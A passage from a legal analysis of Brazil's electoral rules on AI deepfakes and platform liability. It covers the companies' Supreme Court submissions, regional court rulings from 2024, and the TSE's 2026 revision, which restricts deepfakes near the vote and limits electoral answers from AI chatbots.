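Both companies explained their reasoning on liability to the Supreme Court in the cases on Article 19. Google's *Audiência Pública de 28 e 29 de março de 2023* (2023), the slides for a public hearing there, argued that most harmful content is removed without a court order. Google removed more than a million YouTube videos in Brazil in 2022, about 10,000 of them for election misinformation, but received only 1,724 judicial requests for removal in the year to June 2022.

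The slides also argued that the content that reaches court is usually contested. About half of the lawsuits seeking removal from YouTube fail wholly or partly, and appeal courts reverse nearly 30% of judgments that order removal. These figures are limited evidence, because Google had presumably already removed what it thought clearly unlawful, leaving the harder cases for the courts, and because a lawsuit that fails in part also succeeds in part. But they show that judges often disagree even when they have time to hear both sides, whereas Article 9-E requires platforms to decide immediately.

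Google accepted some removals without a court order, naming child sexual abuse, revenge pornography and copyright as objective situations suited to specific notices. If Congress wanted to add more, Google asked that each notice identify the content unequivocally and give the specific legal ground, and that platforms have adequate time and procedures to analyse it. Article 9-E contains none of these safeguards.

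Meta's fullest statement came shortly after the municipal elections. On 7 November 2024 its Brazilian subsidiary, Facebook Brasil, opposed the federal government's request to join the Article 19 case and argue for wider liability. It stressed that Article 19 had never prevented platforms from removing posts without a court order, and that Meta had removed more than 600,000 items of violence, incitement and hate speech in Brazil during the first-round campaign of 2022. Where platforms refused to act, victims could get urgent orders from the small-claims courts. In the case before the Supreme Court, a judge had granted one on the day the file arrived. (One quick judge does not show that victims usually get orders that fast.)

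Facebook Brasil objected mainly to "disinformation" as a legal category, because users may repost a false claim to criticise it or warn others, and a platform cannot reliably judge their purpose. It also argued that the government was misusing the idea of a duty of care. Under the European Union's Digital Services Act, regulators examine whether a platform's systems reduce harm overall, and a single post does not prove a breach. Facebook Brasil said the government instead wanted to make platforms liable for individual posts. Article 9-D, with its risk assessments and published results, is fairly close to the European model, while Article 9-E is close to the post-by-post liability the company opposed.

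As a fallback in its petition, Facebook Brasil would accept four exceptions to Article 19 if the Supreme Court created any: child sexual exploitation, terrorism, racism, and coups or the violent abolition of democratic government. A platform would be liable if it failed to act diligently within a reasonable time after a notice from the victim or an authority. Article 9-E also covers racism and attacks on democratic government, but the company's list omits two of the article's other categories, election falsehoods and unlabelled AI content.

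### The Supreme Court's ruling of 2025

On 26 June 2025 the Supreme Court held, by eight votes to three, that Article 19 was partly unconstitutional. Until Congress passes a new law, a platform can be liable for unlawful content it fails to remove after an out-of-court notice. For defamation and other offences against honour, liability still requires a court order. For boosted content, the judges presumed the platform liable even without a notice, unless it shows that it acted diligently and within a reasonable time. For a list of very serious content, including antidemocratic acts and terrorism, they made platforms liable for systemic failures to prevent or remove it, so failing to remove a single post is not enough.

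Meta lost on the general rule but kept its distinction between systems and single posts for the most serious content. The government did not get a general category of disinformation.

The judges left electoral legislation and the TSE's own regulations outside the new scheme, so Article 9-E stayed in place, but they did not decide whether it was valid. The argument that it contradicts Article 19 became much weaker because Article 19's rule had largely ceased to apply. The argument that the TSE lacked the power to issue Article 9-E is still available in principle, but the Supreme Court expressly preserved the TSE's regulations and seems unlikely to strike one down on that ground.

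The platform would face liability under either regime for the boosted clip about the clinic. The regimes now differ if an ordinary voter posts an unlabelled clone that defames a candidate. The general rule would let the platform leave the post up without liability until a court ordered its removal, whereas Article 9-E would require immediate removal during the electoral period.

*Contribuições à Resolução do TSE sobre propaganda eleitoral* (2026), a set of proposals from the Brazilian internet research institute IRIS, still treated Article 9-E as in force in February 2026. IRIS proposed letting local judges order immediate removal and open proceedings against a platform when the platform had failed systemically or breached its duty of care in the cases Article 9-E lists.

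### How the companies responded

The court and the platforms changed their cooperation agreements for the 2024 elections. Platforms' basic commitments depended less on these agreements than before, because Article 9-D of the resolution had made complaints channels and published policies compulsory, even for companies that declined to sign.

Google could, however, avoid the advertising rules by refusing political advertising. In April 2024 it announced that it would do so in Brazil from May, just as the deadline for the new archive expired. Poffo and colleagues, citing the news site G1, report that Google considered the court's definition of political content too broad, and thought compliance practically unworkable and likely to lead to fines.

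The complaint that Article 27-A is too broad is reasonable. An advertisement for a petition about a bill, or for a biography of a sitting senator, could count as political even if no campaign was involved, and the platform could not use its own classification as a defence. But the reason Google gave for its withdrawal concerned the archive, so the withdrawal is poor evidence about the effect of Article 9-E, which also applies to unpaid posts.

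NetLab, a research laboratory at the Federal University of Rio de Janeiro that studies online platforms, found that political advertisements still ran on Google's services after the company banned them. Google probably did not recognise these advertisements as political, so they are unlikely to appear in any political archive with their price, payer and audience. In these cases, a rule meant to show voters who was paying to reach them may have left voters knowing less about who paid.

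## Enforcement in the 2024 elections and the revision for 2026

### How a case ran

Enforcement of the rules on posts depended mostly on campaigns suing one another. A party, candidate or coalition would file a complaint with the local electoral judge, who could order a post's removal, fine whoever was responsible, or dismiss the case. The loser could appeal to the state's regional electoral court. If an interim order allowed no ordinary appeal, the regional court could still review it through a writ.

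In *A regulamentação do uso da inteligência artificial pela Resolução-TSE n. 23.732/2024*, Leite and Azeredo (2025) describe a typical case from Ipojuca, in Pernambuco state. Two residents had shared videos on Instagram and in WhatsApp groups that used faked speech over the pictures to accuse the mayor and a councillor of corruption and loan-sharking. A local judge fined them R$20,000. On appeal, they argued that no expert had shown that they made the videos. The regional court answered that it did not matter who made them, since screenshots showed the pair sharing them. It added that anyone could recognise such crude editing without an expert.

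Paraná's regional court was much stricter about the same kind of evidence. It rejected an appeal over a deepfake in a WhatsApp group because screenshots could not reliably establish who was in the group, according to *Construindo Consensos*, the law school IDP's review of regional rulings (Caballero, Ammon and colleagues, 2024).

An order to a platform also had to identify the post precisely. Barreto and Cereguin's slides on TikTok's rules for 2024 treated the specific web address as a requirement for a valid and enforceable removal order. They showed where to find the address of a video or an account in a browser and on a phone. TikTok also wanted the address in requests for user data, for which it offered access logs (IP address, date and time) and any registration details it held.

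Article 38 of the court's advertising rules already required the address that TikTok asked for. But every re-upload has a new address, so unless the company removes copies on its own initiative, the victim has to find each one and go back to the judge. A video forwarded on WhatsApp has no public address.

Court orders accounted for very few of TikTok's removals in 2022, the year for which the slides give figures. The company removed 66,020 videos on its own initiative for breaking its election policy, and 222 web addresses under 90 court orders. These figures predate the AI rules and exclude complaints that TikTok rejected. By 2024, its policy banned unlabelled realistic synthetic media, so TikTok could remove an unlabelled fake without anyone citing the resolution.

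### Counting the cases

Caballero and colleagues searched regional rulings for the word "deepfake" and its variants, from when the resolution took effect until 19 September 2024. They found 57 and examined 56, because one was under seal. Of these, 43 were ordinary appeals and nine were writs. The content dated from before 16 August, when official campaigning began, in 51 cases, and it clearly dated from the campaign in only two.

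The number of actual deepfakes was smaller. Three of the first ten rulings in the study's annex did not involve deepfakes or AI, and one of those three was about slogans and hashtags on a would-be candidate's page.

Leite and Azeredo instead searched for "artificial intelligence" in rulings from March to December 2024, and found 310 by panels of regional judges. They noted that not all of them discussed the resolution, and analysed a selection in detail. Their total is higher at least partly because they used a broader term and a longer period, so comparing the two figures doesn't show that fakes multiplied as the vote approached. Neither study counted how many posts the courts ordered removed.

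Caballero and colleagues found that the courts considered the content electoral in 34 cases and not electoral in 14, while the question did not apply in nine. A finding that the content was not electoral normally ended the case, because electoral courts have no jurisdiction over material unconnected with the contest, which Brazilian lawyers call an "electoral indifferent". The question came up so often because nearly all the posts predated the campaign. Before the campaign, criticism of a rival generally counts as unlawful early advertising only if it asks people not to vote for the rival, seriously offends their honour, or spreads a known falsehood.

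### What counted as a deepfake

In São Paulo, Tabata Amaral, who was preparing to run for mayor, posted a video with the face of the incumbent, Ricardo Nunes, on the body of Ken from the film *Barbie*. Nunes's party asked the courts to remove it. The local judge refused, and in July 2024 the regional court unanimously upheld the refusal. It found that the video contained no request to vote for or against anyone. It described a deepfake as a forgery that makes it hard to tell reality from manipulation, and reasoned that no voter could think the mayor had left politics to become Barbie's boyfriend.

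A month later, the regional court of Minas Gerais ruled on a video from Uberlândia in which a candidate for deputy mayor received a hug from his late grandfather, who had been mayor four times. The video carried a notice that AI had made it. The court ordered its immediate removal, under threat of a fine. Even assuming that the video had misled nobody and had not affected the race, the court considered the ban on deepfakes total, applying with or without a label and also covering the months before the campaign.

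The Minas Gerais court kept closer to the text of the resolution, whose definition of a deepfake expressly includes dead people and does not require realism. The São Paulo court instead took its test of deception from the ordinary meaning of the word. But the São Paulo result is easier to defend, because removing an obvious joke about a mayor restricts political speech without protecting any voter from being misled.

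Most of the satire in the two studies survived. The regional court of Mato Grosso do Sul allowed a councillor's video in which a text-to-speech voice mocked the potholes in his town. In Rio Grande do Sul, the court allowed a picture of two would-be candidates as clowns, on the ground that it was a crude montage made without AI. (The definition covers only audio and video, so the court could have stopped there.)

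The regional court of Maranhão went further and allowed a video that did use AI. The video imitated Brazil's main television news programme, with the presenter announcing that the councillors of Icatu had recently turned up after being missing for more than three years. The court found that it was biting humour, involved no sophisticated manipulation and did not ask people to vote against anyone. Rosário and Pereira (2024), in *Inteligência artificial e democracia*, consider this a landmark ruling and argue that courts should read the deepfake ban together with the constitutional protection of political criticism.

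The same court reached the opposite result on a video from Santa Luzia, in which local politicians seemed to confess, in AI-generated voices, to belonging to a candidate's gang. The judges conceded that lawyers might find the editing crude, but they would not assume that all of the town's voters, about 45,000 people with very different levels of schooling, would recognise the video as fake. They added that the rule allowing labelled AI content did not make a deepfake of this kind lawful. The two rulings are probably consistent, since a joke about absent councillors is a much milder accusation than a confession of organised corruption, but they give platform moderators little guidance.

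Missing labels seem to have mattered less than one might expect. Caballero and colleagues list the articles that formed the basis for 22 of the rulings, and the label rule is not among them. At least one ruling in their annex did apply the rule, to a video from Serra Talhada, in Pernambuco. Someone had cut a councillor's speech so that his criticism of the mayor seemed aimed at her predecessor.

Courts also disagreed about proof of AI use. In Minas Gerais, a local judge fined a council candidate R$50,000 and barred her from elections for eight years, partly over a video the judge considered a deepfake. The regional court annulled the judgment because no expert had examined the audio. The appeal judge could see that someone had cut the recording but could not say with the necessary certainty that anyone had used AI.

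### WhatsApp groups

Messaging apps figured in 21 or 22 of the rulings that Caballero and colleagues reviewed (they give both numbers). Courts usually treated a private group as private conversation unless the content had spread, or was likely to. The two studies report these results:

| Regional court | Where the content circulated | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Goiás | A group of 108, in a city with over 150,000 voters | Lawful, with no proof that it went viral |
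| Santa Catarina | A private group | Not punishable, although AI had put false words in a candidate's mouth |
| Sergipe | Groups, with no evidence of wide circulation | Lawful, although the audio was fake |
| Pernambuco | Groups with 308 members in total | Unlawful |
| Maranhão | An open group of more than 700 | Unlawful |

The deepfake ban sets no minimum audience size. The courts took that requirement from older case law on campaign messages, where it makes more sense. A leaflet sent to a hundred friends does little harm, but a convincing fake can spread beyond a group of a hundred within minutes, and by the time anyone can prove it went viral, removing the original will achieve little.

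### Platform liability in practice

None of the rulings that Leite and Azeredo or Caballero and colleagues discuss holds a platform liable under Article 9-E, the rule on failure to remove high-risk content immediately. The people who faced fines or removal orders in these cases had made or shared the posts. Platforms may have been held liable in other cases, since both searches covered only regional rulings containing AI-related words and would have missed a first-instance judgment, a TSE decision, or a hate-speech case without AI.

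Other signs also suggest that the platform rules were little used. Caballero and colleagues discuss the Article 9-D duties under the heading of unexplored potential, and report strong indications that the TSE lacked the sanctions and procedures to enforce them. When they finished their search, less than three weeks before the vote, the court's public archive of removal decisions was still empty.

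They also found no rulings on sexual deepfakes, although the press had reported at least three cases involving women in politics, all still under investigation. One likely reason is that a complaint about unlawful advertising must include proof of who made the content or that the candidate who benefited knew of it. Victims of anonymous images can rarely provide either. A duty on platforms would help most in these cases, because a company can remove an image without knowing who made it.

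### Did the rules deter anyone?

The number of court cases doesn't measure how well the rules deterred fakes, because it rises if campaigns make more of them but also if rivals complain more readily. Measuring deterrence would require knowing how much AI content circulated and how much would have circulated without the rules.

Santano's *Uma aproximação ao uso de inteligência artificial nas eleições brasileiras* gives some evidence of how much AI content circulated. Between 4 September and 28 October 2024, the observer group Transparência Eleitoral Brasil followed 975 TikTok accounts belonging to candidates, influencers and media outlets. It also searched TikTok for terms such as "deepfake" and "election", and worked with another project tracking AI content. After checking suspicious videos with a detection tool, the group was left with only 20 items suspected of using AI. Most were humorous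 or satirical, and none had a wide impact. Some joked about a romance between Amaral and a rival candidate, Pablo Marçal. Santano thought these might break the law on political violence against women even though they were satire.

Twenty items is very few, but the method would have missed a lot. A search for "deepfake" finds videos that mention deepfakes, and a deceptive campaign has every reason to avoid the word. The observers chose TikTok after Meta closed CrowdTangle, a free tool for tracking public posts on Facebook and Instagram, in August 2024. They did not cover WhatsApp, where many of the court cases began.

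Santano concludes that the results confirm the resolution's initial effectiveness, but other explanations fit them equally well. The observers had expected little AI disinformation from the start, and perhaps local campaigns had no great use for it in 2024. There is no way to tell which explanation is right without a comparable count from before the rules, or testimony from campaigns that had considered a deepfake and decided against it.

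### The 2026 consultation

The TSE revised the rules for the October 2026 general election. It accepted written contributions on a new draft until 30 January and held hearings from 3 to 5 February.

The TSE's table of contributions again has no column for authors. The entry from the broadcasters' association ABERT, which represents about 2,500 radio and television companies, is only a request to speak at the hearings, with technical proposals to follow. The rapporteur marked it "not accepted", presumably because it contained no amendment. The rapporteur also rejected an unsigned proposal to let broadcasters report on would-be candidates' live streams.

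The rapporteur rejected another unsigned proposal that would have suited the platforms. It would have required concrete proof of significant potential harm to the election and ruled out liability without fault. A proposal to extend Article 9-E to services that generate banned deepfakes also failed, even though it exempted any service that had acted diligently and within a reasonable time.

Federal deputy Erika Hilton and others complained that platforms had suppressed lawful campaign posts about cannabis and drug policy in four successive elections. They asked for a right to a defence and an appeal when a platform removes a post. The rapporteur also refused their proposal, but the final rules include a much narrower version of it.

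Some civil-society groups had more success with their proposals. The TSE adopted limits on AI chatbots proposed by the Brazilian organisations Aláfia Lab, ARTIGO 19, IRIS and InternetLab, according to Boselli, Nóbrega and colleagues (2026), in *Resolução 23.755/2026 do TSE e a propaganda eleitoral na internet*, a technical note by staff of the first three. Speakers at the hearings also attacked a draft provision that would have let individuals pay to boost criticism of public administration before the campaign, and the court later dropped it.

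### Resolution 23.755

From 72 hours before the election until 24 hours after it, the revised rules (Resolution 23.755 of 2 March 2026) ban anyone from publishing, reposting or boosting new AI content that uses the image, voice or statements of a candidate or public figure, even if it is labelled. Boselli and colleagues suggest that the court had in mind a fake video from Buenos Aires in 2025, in which former president Mauricio Macri seemed to withdraw his party's candidate hours before the vote.

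They also point out that the new ban may largely repeat the old one, since deepfakes of real people were already unlawful at any time. But the new ban also covers still images, so even a labelled AI photograph of a candidate becomes unlawful in the last three days. It applies whether or not the content could deceive anyone, which makes it harder for a court to allow a joke like the Ken video, unless the court again finds that the joke was not electoral.

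The limits on chatbots apply to any company that offers an AI system, even if the user asks for the prohibited answer. The system may not rank or recommend candidates or parties, express an electoral preference, or favour or disfavour anyone directly or indirectly. Boselli and colleagues cite a survey in which 9.7% of Brazilians used chatbots as a source of information, and they welcome the rule because chatbots give wrong answers in private, where nobody else can correct them. The ban on recommending a vote is clear, but the ban on indirectly favouring or disfavouring someone is much harder to apply. For example, if a voter asks whether a candidate has a criminal conviction, a truthful "yes" disfavours that candidate.

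AI providers also may not create or alter sexual or nude images of candidates. This rule suits the problem better than the 2024 complaints procedure because it is meant to prevent such images from being made.

For platforms, the most important changes are in Article 9-E. In 2024 it covered unlabelled synthetic content, but it now covers any synthetic content that breaks the resolution's bans, so a company can be liable for leaving up a labelled deepfake such as the Uberlândia video. The TSE did not change the definition of a deepfake, so platforms must immediately decide a question that regional courts had answered in opposite ways.

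The article now also requires a platform that knows an electoral court has ordered a post's removal to immediately remove identical or substantially equivalent posts, without a new order. The judge can also have other platforms notified. The victim of the cloned voice promising to close a clinic would no longer need a separate order for each copy.

The rules on paid content are less coherent. Article 28 makes a platform liable for boosted content only if it disobeys a specific court order, and the revision adds four exceptions: unfounded attacks on the voting system, incitement of crimes against democracy, calls to overturn the constitutional order, and political violence against women. These exceptions don't cover an unlabelled clone of a candidate's voice. If a campaign boosts one, Article 28 seems to let the platform wait for a court order, while Article 9-E seems to require immediate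 removal. Boselli and colleagues urged the TSE to say which rule prevails. Letting Article 28 prevail would be odd, because it would protect platforms more for paid posts than for free ones, the reverse of the Supreme Court's 2025 ruling on Article 19.

The new due-process duties apply only to those four exceptions. A platform that removes such a post must tell the user why and allow an appeal, and the user can ask a court to restore the post by showing that it was lawful. Boselli and colleagues call these protections pioneering but very restricted. The provisions don't extend them to a voter whose unpaid joke is removed because a moderator mistook it for a deepfake.

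Two changes respond to the difficulty of proving AI use. Electoral courts may now sign agreements with universities for expert help. A judge may also shift the burden of proof if showing the manipulation would be excessively onerous for the complainant. The defendant must then explain how and at what stages AI was used, and show that the information is true. This would have helped some complainants in 2024, but it also lets a candidate caught on a genuine recording call it synthetic and leave the person who posted it to prove otherwise. That may be impossible for someone who merely received the file. Judges must give reasons for shifting the burden, and the rule's effect will depend heavily on how demanding they are before they do so.

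The revision also requires platforms to draw up compliance plans with measures for each rule, deadlines and measurable indicators. A company needs a plan before it can register to sell political boosting. Boselli and colleagues infer that companies which refuse such advertising need no plan, although the article's opening words cover application providers in general. If they are right, Google, which withdrew from political advertising in 2024, would need no plan for as long as it stays out. The article has no provision on whether the plans must be public. If they remain confidential, voters and researchers will be unable to compare what a platform promised with what it did.
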